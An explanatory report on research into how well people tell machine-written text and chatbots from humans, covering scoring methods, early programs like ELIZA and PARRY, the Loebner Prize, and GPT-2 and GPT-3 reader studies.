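# How quickly people lost the ability to tell AI text and AI conversation partners from human ones

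## How tests of telling people from machines work and are scored

Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly tested whether people can tell human writing from the output of language models, which are computer programs that write text. Within a few years, untrained judges were doing no better than guessing. But people who use language models daily for their own writing can still pick out machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

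In these tests, a judge decides whether a text or chat partner is human or machine. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% when the two are equally likely. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes research in which judges were 50 to 52% accurate on short self-descriptions, across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% accurate on poetry. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review that covers images as well as text, includes studies with accuracies as low as 28% and as high as 85%. These results are hard to interpret without knowing what the judges had in front of them, what they could do with it, and how the researchers counted the answers.

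### Why a language model's output resembles human writing

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the words that really came next a higher probability. This lowers the log loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the true next word. To write, the model picks a word at random according to its estimated probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

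That procedure makes a model's text resemble real text, even though it doesn't reward fooling a reader. Cao and Vempala (2025) proved a version of this in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They define a distinguisher as any rule that looks at a window of k tokens, together with the text before it, and returns yes or no. The rule's advantage, α, is how much more often it returns yes for the model's text than for real text. If a rule has an advantage, one can lower the model's loss by at least α²/4k by making the continuations that the rule flags slightly less likely. So any rule that can tell the model's text from real text can be used to improve the model. Once training has pushed the loss so low that a slightly larger model would barely improve on it, no rule below a certain size has more than a small advantage.

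A human judge is a distinguisher in this sense, though a messy one. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and it gives no date by which real models should fool people. Companies also train their chatbots further to answer as helpful assistants, which makes their output less like ordinary human writing. Some experiments therefore give the model a persona prompt, which instructs it to imitate a human character and way of writing.

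### Three designs

In a reading test, judges see finished text and cannot question its author. They can reread the text, look for mistakes and compare it with other things they have read, but if it contains no clues, they have no way to get any. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran a typical reading test for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They recruited 780 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them five passages of stories, local news or recipes, each a little over 100 words long. The judges rated every passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their ratings.

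In a Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, the judge can ask questions. The judge is called the interrogator, and the hidden human or machine is called the witness. In a two-party test, the interrogator chats with one witness and then says whether it is human. The interrogator can ask trick questions, follow up on a strange answer, or ask about something that happened that morning. A witness's pass rate is the share of its conversations in which the interrogator calls it human.

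In a three-party test, an interrogator talks with a human and a machine at the same time, and can ask both the same question and compare their replies. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave interrogators five minutes to talk with both, then made them pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, which equals 100% minus the interrogators' accuracy.

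The three-party test is stricter on the machine because the machine has to seem at least as human as a real person in every game. A two-party pass rate means little without the human pass rate for comparison, because interrogators are suspicious of humans too. In the two-party experiment in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged the human witnesses to be human only 66% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 49.7% with its most successful prompt, which is close to chance but well below the human rate.

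### Accuracy, sensitivity and leaning

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right. It mixes how well judges separate the two sources with how readily they give one of the two answers. Psychologists have a standard method, signal detection theory, for pulling these apart. Treat machine text as the thing to detect. The hit rate H is the share of machine texts that judges call machine, and the false alarm rate F is the share of human texts that they call machine. Sensitivity is then

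d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) about −1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot separate the sources at all, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, and larger values mean better separation. Leaning towards one answer has its own measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. With machine text as the signal, a positive c means that judges lean towards "human".

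Two groups of judges can answer "human" equally often and still differ in accuracy and d′, as an invented example shows. The first group reads 100 human texts and 100 machine texts and calls 65% of each kind "human". It gets 65 human texts and 35 machine texts right, so its accuracy is 50%. H and F are both 35%, and d′ is zero. The second group has some skill. It also answers "human" 130 times out of 200, but 75 of those answers are for human texts and 55 are for machine texts. Its accuracy is 60% and its d′ is 0.55. The last row of the table swaps the 75 and the 55.

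| Judges | Human texts called "human" | Machine texts called "human" | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 50% | 0 | 0.39 |
| Some skill | 75 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Skill reversed | 55 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 40% | −0.55 | 0.40 |

The no-skill row closely matches a real result. When Clark and colleagues mixed human passages with passages from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, their judges answered "human" about 65% of the time and were right 49.9% of the time. A strong leaning toward one answer can also lower accuracy without changing skill. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two imaginary people in a memory test who both have a d′ of 2, but one is right 84% of the time and the other only 74%, because the second says "yes" far too readily.

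Leaning toward one answer distorts results most when a study reports a score for machine texts alone. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 44.6% of truthful machine-written texts as machine-written, which the paper describes as below the 50% baseline. But this is a hit rate, which depends on how often participants answer "machine", so 50% is not a valid baseline for it. The no-skill judges in the table would have scored 35% because they answer "human" more often than "machine". Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) leaned the same way when judging social media posts. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test items from only one source and then compute an accuracy.

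The same arithmetic is useful for two-party Turing tests. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) bases its title claim on GPT-4's pass rate of 54%, which was not significantly different from 50%. But human witnesses in that experiment passed 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. These pass rates correspond to a hit rate (H) of 46% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 33%, which give a d′ of about 0.34, so the interrogators were poor at the task but better than chance.

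Three-party tests avoid most of this. The interrogator must pick one of the two witnesses, so a general readiness to say "human" can't distort the score, and accuracy alone is a fair measure of sensitivity. A habit of always picking the left-hand chat would only add noise if the researchers shuffle the positions. For comparison with other designs, d′ is √2 times z(accuracy), if the usual bell-curve assumptions hold.

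Researchers also have to decide how to treat "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were AI, excluded these answers from the d′ calculation. This is reasonable, but the resulting score covers only the cases in which people gave a definite answer.

### Why a chance result needs a control

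"No better than chance" is a null result, meaning the researchers looked for a difference and did not find one. Judges who click at random to collect their fee would also score about 50%. This is a practical concern, since Clark and colleagues rejected 445 participants across their experiments, 18.6% of the total, for explanations that were copied, vague, or inconsistent with the participants' own ratings.

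To check that judges are paying attention, researchers usually include a control, a machine so bad that attentive judges should catch it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used a small model with no context and extra randomness in its output, and mixed its news articles with human ones. Judges were right 86% of the time about the control's articles and 52% of the time about those from the full GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49 to 54%). The judges were paying attention and the method could detect a difference, so the 52% is evidence about GPT-3. In Turing tests, the control is ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It passed 22% of the time in the 2024 two-party experiment and won 23% of its games in Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment.

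A control this crude shows only that judges would notice a large difference. They might still miss a small one that more data would reveal, and the width of the interval shows how large a missed difference could be. GPT-4's 54% in the two-party test had an interval of 44 to 63%, so a sizeable difference is still possible. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports a much more precise null result for news texts, with human and machine texts differing by 0.04 standard deviations across more than 2,300 ratings. But participants who reported more familiarity with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), so a group can score at chance on average even when some of its members do better.

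### What a score below 50% means

A judge with 27% accuracy does worse than one with no information, who would be right half the time. To be wrong that reliably, the judge must be responding to a real difference between the human and the machine but taking it as a sign of the wrong one. Reversing all of that judge's answers would give 73% accuracy. Cao and Vempala use the same reversal in their mathematics, flipping a distinguisher's outputs when its advantage is negative.

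The 73% is the actual win rate of GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, in the three-party test when it had a persona prompt, and it corresponds to a d′ of roughly −0.87. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people mixing up the response buttons. With human and machine text, a likelier cause is that judges hold mistaken beliefs about how machines write. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, reports that people tend to judge text as human when it is more grammatical and has shorter words, although the human texts were less grammatical and had slightly longer words. A footnote in the GPT-3 paper had already raised the possibility that accuracy might drop below 50% if a model's articles were consistently more impressive than human ones.

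According to the same footnote, many individual participants scored below 50%, but each judged a limited number of articles, so luck alone would produce many scores slightly below 50%. A below-chance score is meaningful only if it is based on enough judgments to rule out luck and covers both human and machine text.

### Absent traces and missed traces

A score of 50% doesn't show whether the text contained no clues to its origin or the judges missed them.

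If the trace is absent, no judge, human or software, can do better. The largest gap between H and F that any judge could achieve is the total variation distance between human and machine text. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the best attainable accuracy is 50% plus half that gap, so a gap of 10 points limits every judge to 55%. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that when the two kinds of text overlap almost completely, even the best detector does only slightly better than guessing.

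Full overlap is a demanding condition, however, and it depends on how much text the judge gets. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and machine text differ at all, the gap approaches its maximum exponentially fast as samples accumulate. Suppose a cue, meaning a feature that a judge treats as a sign of the source, appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. A judge who relies on it will be right 60% of the time with a single text. Given 25 independent texts by the same author, a judge who goes with the majority will be right about 85% of the time, and given 101 texts, about 98%. A judge can therefore detect a difference over an account's whole history that is almost impossible to detect in one post.

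Chance scores from ordinary readers don't show whether the text has no trace of its machine origin or the readers missed it. Finding out requires measuring the text separately from the judge, as Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond pass or fail*, or using better judges. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) used 19 native speakers with advanced expertise, many of them language model researchers, to estimate the upper limit of what a human reader can detect. If a panel like that also scored 50%, it would be much more likely that the text had no trace.

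## 1950 to 2018: the first chatbots and contests

Decades before language models, simple programs sometimes passed for people. The most successful played characters who had an excuse for strange or empty answers, such as a psychotherapist, a paranoid patient or a boy writing in a foreign language. They did much worse when judges knew how such programs worked and could ask anything.

### Turing's imitation game

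In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart from the interrogator and are known only as X and Y. The interrogator reads their typed answers and decides which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator choose correctly. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman would not help because the man can write the same thing.

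Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. If men fooled their interrogators in 40% of games, a machine would also have to fool them in 40% to match the men. Later in the paper, Turing described a version in which a man plays against the machine, which is closer to today's three-party test.

The interrogator could ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write because it "never could write poetry", and for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, as a person might. Turing assumed that a machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. He admitted that this put machines at a disadvantage, since a man pretending to be a machine would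 be caught at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. But he thought the objection wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well anyway.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the first famous conversation program, which he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It turned a user's own sentences into replies and had no knowledge of sonnets or arithmetic.

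The program looks for keywords, each of which has templates. Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". One template for "you" matches any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you". It splits this sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template's rule drops the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work just as well with "admire" or a nonsense word in place of "hate".

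Some keywords outrank others. Given "I know everybody laughed at me", the program responds to "everybody" rather than "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. It replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". If a sentence has no keyword, the program prints a filler such as "Please go on" or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum wrote the rules to imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. He chose this role because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, rather than concluding that he has never heard of boats.

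Weizenbaum reported that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He gave no numbers, and he asked what kind of experiment would make the observation rigorous. He attributed the illusion mainly to users crediting the program with background knowledge and insight. Even an odd reply could improve their opinion of it if they could think of an interpretation. He expected the illusion to break down once the interpretations became too strained.

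Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary demanded to be left alone with the program, and that some practising psychiatrists thought it could become an almost automatic form of therapy. These stories are often told alongside the Turing test, but they are about something slightly different, because someone can confide in a program, or credit it with understanding, while knowing it is a program.

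### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, ran the first controlled experiments of this kind. His program, PARRY, simulated a patient with paranoia. It classified each of the interviewer's sentences as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, then adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. A question about the patient's sex life, for instance, counted as an insult and raised anger. PARRY then picked a reply from lists its programmers had written. When it recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked something like "What do you mean?", continued the current topic, or brought up a new one.

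The first trial tested whether PARRY seemed paranoid. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype and rate how paranoid each was. Another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. Of the 41 psychiatrists, 15 rated the program more paranoid, 20 rated the patient more paranoid, and six rated them equally.

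One of the researchers helped PARRY by correcting the interviewers' spelling mistakes before the program received their sentences. The researchers also didn't tell the interviewers that a program might be involved, because they had learned that people who know this ask questions designed to expose it.

Only afterwards did Colby's group ask judges to pick out the machine. They sent a pair of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists. Colby (1974), in *Validation*, a draft book chapter, gives the results, along with those of a later trial that used a deliberately bad version of the program:

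| Judges | Program | Replies | Right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) | 36 to 67% |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) | 36 to 60% |
| Psychiatrists | PARRY with random replies | 69 | 34 (49%) | 39 to 63% |

The first two rows are less remarkable for a program from the early 1970s than they look, because the judges only read transcripts, and the psychiatrists who had done the interviews were looking for symptoms, not for a machine. Colby and Hilf (1972) acknowledged in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* that PARRY "would not pass" the ideal test, in which expert judges would conduct the interviews themselves.

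The third row casts more doubt on the test. The random version used PARRY's stock of replies but ignored what the interviewer had typed. Psychiatrists should have been able to tell this control from a patient, but they couldn't, and Colby concluded that the test was weak.

The transcripts did contain signs that PARRY was a machine. When Colby asked other psychiatrists to rate the replies on separate scales, they scored PARRY higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness. The random version scored higher still. Readers could evidently notice that the replies were odd, but they would also expect odd replies from a psychiatric patient. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY had diagnosed brain damage because they took its trouble with language for a symptom.

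Weizenbaum answered the experiment with a parody, quoted in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994). He announced a program that simulated an autistic patient by never responding, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the first regular public chatbot contest. It ran every year from 1991 until 2019 (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025, *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*). Loebner offered $100,000 to the first program that passed a full Turing test, and a smaller prize each year for the best entry. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he wrote that his main purpose was to develop the test itself, which researchers and philosophers had discussed for decades without taking steps to carry it out.

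The organisers of the first contest, at Boston's Computer Museum, knew that no program could survive open questioning. They therefore restricted each conversation to one topic and told the judges to use no "trickery or guile". They found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and picked people without special expertise in computer science. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans, then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the humans began. (The organisers had planned on four humans, but the rented computers failed.)

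On average the judges ranked both humans above every program, but five of the ten judged the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. The other five programs together were judged human only three times out of a possible 50. By Shieber's count, three judges also took one of the humans for a machine. She was chatting about Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human could know so much about him.

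Shieber, a computer scientist who served as a referee, thought an accident of the scoring might explain one or two of the judges' errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the witnesses were human. Only two humans were left, so a judge who mistook one of them for a program had to call some program human to reach two.

Weintraub's choice of topic explains more. His program repeated the judges' words with the pronouns swapped, much as ELIZA did, and often got them wrong. When one judge accused it of being difficult, it produced a question ending "difficult for you aren't i?". Another program's topic was burgundy wines, where a reply like that would have looked like a malfunction, but Weintraub's was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense counted as staying on the subject. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the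 loophole.

After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have detected his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules banned the first as trickery and also banned the second. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, had argued in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to drastically overestimate programs.

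Weintraub won the next two contests. According to Education Week's *Answers* (1994), judges at the third mistook two of the five humans for programs, and one judge ranked Weintraub's program above both. The rules again limited judges to a set topic at each terminal, and referees walked around the room to enforce them (Education Week, 1994).

In 1995 the organisers dropped the restrictions, so judges could talk about anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. All the judges that year also worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from the open questions and how much from judges who knew what to ask.

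Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994 with a program suited to a single topic, prepared for the open contest by inventing a character. His program played a cleaner who could barely read, so he knew nothing from books or newspapers, and who missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner could also talk about his boss, who suspected him of stealing a radio. In the transcript that Hutchens prints, the program does well when the judge asks about the cleaner's job and his boss. When the judge asks about anything else, it replies "Huh?" or "Beats me".

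Whalen lost to Weintraub and attributed this to his own refusal to use non sequiturs, which Weintraub's program produced constantly. Loebner required the organisers to award a prize every year, so the program that was best at evading questions could win even when all the programs did badly.

Entrants and critics agreed that the Loebner Prize rewarded tricks. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, Hutchens wrote the winning program of 1996. He called his own entries "glorious hacks" and argued that the test depends only on fooling people, which can be very easy. Rahimov and colleagues list similar complaints about ELIZA-style gimmicks and about untrained judges who decided quickly. The complaint about judges fits 1991 much better than 1995.

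The programs improved slowly. A decade after the first contest, de Aenlle (2001) reported from London in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* that the entrants were still far from human conversation.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a program had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". Developers in Saint Petersburg made the program, Eugene Goostman, which simulated a 13-year-old boy, according to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported that 30 judges held five-minute typed conversations with humans and programs, and that a program had to fool more than 30% of the judges to pass. Eugene fooled 33% and beat four other programs, according to The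 Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014).

The threshold is hard to defend. It matches a prediction that Turing made about machines around the year 2000, but *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prediction was separate from his criterion. His game has no fixed threshold, because it compares the machine with a human player. The sample was also small, since a third of 30 judges is ten people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 51%.

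Critics also objected to Eugene's character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian. Physics Today reported their complaint that it masked the program's odd replies. In 1991 the organisers had needed rules to keep judges away from questions the programs couldn't handle. Eugene's judges could ask about anything, but a wrong or confused answer was weak evidence that they were talking to a program, because a child writing in a foreign language might well have given the same one.

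## 2019 to 2021: readers' accuracy from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Between 2019 and 2021, untrained readers' accuracy at telling short machine-written texts from human ones fell to chance. With OpenAI's GPT-3, it was at chance for several kinds of writing. Some groups of readers had already been close to guessing on text from its predecessor, GPT-2, but others did much better on GPT-2 text after studying a few examples or when software flagged suspicious passages.

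### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It built four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models generally write more coherently, and OpenAI worried that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. In February it therefore released only the smallest version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% the size of the full model. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

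OpenAI spread the release over nine months to study the risks of each model before releasing a larger one and to give other researchers time to work on defences, according to its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It also hoped the public would become a little more sceptical of written text in that time. In May it published sample texts from all four models, including the two it was still holding back, partly so that people could practise spotting such text. It gave outside research groups, including one at Cornell University, early access to the larger models.

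OpenAI could delay only its own model, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news and to detect it. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2, and it was public within four months of GPT-2's first release (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022, *Machine Generated Text*).

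Crothers and his co-authors conclude that measures like OpenAI's only delay open access. That is fair, though OpenAI had planned only a delay. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. It had also monitored public forums, where people had discussed misusing GPT-2, but it found little evidence that anyone was doing so.

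### Cornell's credibility study

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain measured how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraph or two. The researchers generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the selections from the smallest of these versions, with 355 million parameters, credible about 66% of the time, and those from the other two about 75% of the time. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

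Kreps and McCain ran a second study without picking the best outputs by hand, since doing so makes a model look better than it is. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people from Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

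Many readers noticed that something was wrong. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another pointed out that a story had left the United States out of the UN Security Council. Several suspected "fake news". But none of the 600 readers said in their written comments that a story had no human author.

Nobody had asked the readers who or what wrote the stories, so their answers don't measure how well they could have told the difference. The setup does resemble ordinary reading, where people get no warning that a machine may have written the text. In 2019 the possibility apparently didn't occur to readers, even when a story made no sense. Solaiman and colleagues report that participants who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources often still called a story credible because it seemed plausible. The second study included no real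 articles, so its scores can't show how close GPT-2 came to the Times.

### How the choice of words affects detection

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked readers whether a person or a machine had written the text. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and varied the rule for picking each word from the model's estimated probabilities.

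Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle on the", and the model gives "stove" a probability of 50%, "hob" 25%, "table" 15% and "floor" 6%. The remaining 4% is spread over the rest of its roughly 50,000-token vocabulary, nearly all of which would be absurd here. The simplest way to choose the next word is to pick at random according to these probabilities, which would produce an absurd word about once in 25 tries. If every step were like this, a passage of 192 tokens would contain about eight absurd words. The model has to continue from each of them, so one bad choice can send the rest of the passage off course.

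Two common methods avoid this by setting the probability of unlikely words to zero:

- Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words, k. With k = 3, the program can choose only "stove", "hob" or "table". It divides their probabilities by 0.9 so that they add up to 100% again, which raises "stove" from 50% to about 56%.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set total, p. With p = 0.96, it keeps all four named words. The number of words it keeps changes from step to step. It is small when the model is confident and large when many words would fit.

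Readers notice contradictions, nonsense and strange phrases, which often start with an unlikely word. They are much worse at noticing that a text uses common words slightly too often, which happens when the program generating it excludes uncommon ones. Detection software notices this overuse more easily than it notices nonsense, so it did best on the passages that people found hardest.

Ippolito and colleagues compared top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) and unrestricted sampling. Judges first saw 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. They guessed again each time the excerpt doubled in length, up to the full 192 tokens, or roughly 140 words. Half the passages were human text from the web.

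Mechanical Turk workers scored around 50% even after seeing the full passage. Of their "definitely" answers, more than 70% were "definitely human". The researchers then went through ten examples with a group of university students and gave them the same test. The students' overall accuracy on full passages was 71.4%, and the best of them reached 85% or more. The students' accuracy was 64% on top-k text, 77% on nucleus text and 71% on unrestricted text.

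Oddly, nucleus sampling fooled the students less often than sampling with no restriction. The difference is probably noise, because each figure is based on only about 80 judgments of machine passages, and the researchers treated the two methods as equally hard to detect. The low score for top-k is easier to explain. At p = 0.96, nucleus sampling left the program more than 500 words to choose from at an average step, compared with 40 for top-k. Ippolito and colleagues suggested that p would have to be much lower to make the text noticeably more convincing.

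The students had seen examples, but they may also have been more motivated or better readers to begin with, so the examples may not explain the whole gap between their score and the workers'. Their score does show that the passages contained clues the workers missed. Untrained readers like the workers were already at chance in 2019, a year before GPT-3, on text from a model smaller than the largest GPT-2.

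### Showing readers which words were predictable

Software can make some of the missed clues visible. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that colours each word of a text by its rank in a language model's list of likely next words: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000, and purple for all others. Because programs usually generate likely words, machine text is mostly green and yellow. Human writers used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often.

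Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing tested the tool. Each had 90 seconds to judge five texts without the colours, then got a short tutorial and judged five more with them. In each round, two texts came from the New York Times, two from GPT-2, and one from Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for reporting local sports results and governors' races. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them.

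The starting score is less impressive than it looks, because three of every five texts were machine-written and a student who always answered "machine" would have scored 60%. The students also trusted more of Heliograf's texts (68.6%) than GPT-2's (51.4%), so part of their difficulty came from texts that GPT-2 didn't write. Everyone used the colours in the second round, so practice and the tutorial may account for some of the improvement. But an 18-point rise is large for five practice texts and a short tutorial, especially since workers in other experiments of the period improved little with practice.

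Gehrmann and colleagues also found that the tool drew students' attention to habits they could look for without it. In one GPT-2 story, the model repeated the name Pérez where a human writer would have switched to "he". A program could avoid the green highlighting by choosing less likely words, but this would make its text less coherent and so easier for people to catch.

### GPT-3's news articles

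In 2020 OpenAI tested readers on articles written by eight GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Its researchers took 25 titles and subtitles from newser.com, a news website. They gave each model three other news articles as examples and had it write an article of about 200 words for each title. To keep people from picking the best results, a program generated five versions of each article and selected the one closest in length to the real article.

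About 80 people in the United States took the test for each model, and nobody took it twice. They read 25 articles, about half of them written by humans. When one group saw the human article for a title, another group saw the model's version, so readers couldn't tell the answer from the topic. Readers could answer "I don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers when they calculated accuracy.

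| Model | Parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83 to 90% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72 to 80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58 to 65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64 to 72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59 to 65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58 to 65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56 to 63% |
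| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52 to 58% |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 52% | 49 to 54% |

Accuracy fell unevenly, by 24 percentage points in total, as the models grew 1,400-fold. More than half of the fall came between the two smallest models. Readers were then more accurate with the 760-million-parameter model than with the 350-million one, and their accuracy hardly changed between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Different people judged each model, which may explain some of this unevenness. The researchers excluded 24 of the 81 participants in the 760-million group for failing an "internet check question", far more than in any other group.

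Readers spent more time on the articles as the models got larger, so carelessness doesn't explain the overall decline in accuracy. They also answered "I don't know" more often, 7.8% of the time for the largest model compared with 3.6% for the control.

Longer articles might have given the largest model more chances to make a mistake. Judges in the experiment by Ippolito and colleagues had become more accurate as they saw more of a passage. OpenAI therefore ran a second test, using 12 Reuters world news stories and versions of about 500 words written by GPT-3. Readers saw each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and answered comprehension questions, which encouraged them to read closely. Their accuracy was 88% on the control but again 52% on GPT-3, with an interval of 48 to 57%.

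Accuracy varied widely between articles. It was only 12% for a story about a split in the United Methodist Church. According to the story, about 10% of members left the church in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year. A reader who knew this or looked it up would have had good reason to be suspicious, but participants were told not to look anything up. Even for the easiest article, in which the actor Joaquin Phoenix argues with a television presenter about a tuxedo, accuracy was only 61%, although the article repeats the sentence "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

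The 12% figure covers only one machine-written article, the one readers judged least accurately of the 25, so it is not an example of the below-chance accuracy that OpenAI's paper had raised as a possibility.

### Stories, news and recipes

News might have suited GPT-3 unusually well. Clark and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three genres and, unlike OpenAI, also tested GPT-2 under the same conditions, with the same prompts, settings and method of recruiting readers. This makes theirs the cleanest comparison of the two models from this period.

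The stories came from an online forum for amateur fiction, and all began with "Once upon a time". For local news, the models got a headline and a first sentence to continue. For recipes, they got a title and a list of ingredients. 130 readers judged each combination of model and genre. Overall, readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3.

| Model and training | Stories | News | Recipes | All |
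|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no training | 62% | 57% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-3, no training | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3, written instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-3, practice with examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-3, side-by-side comparisons | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

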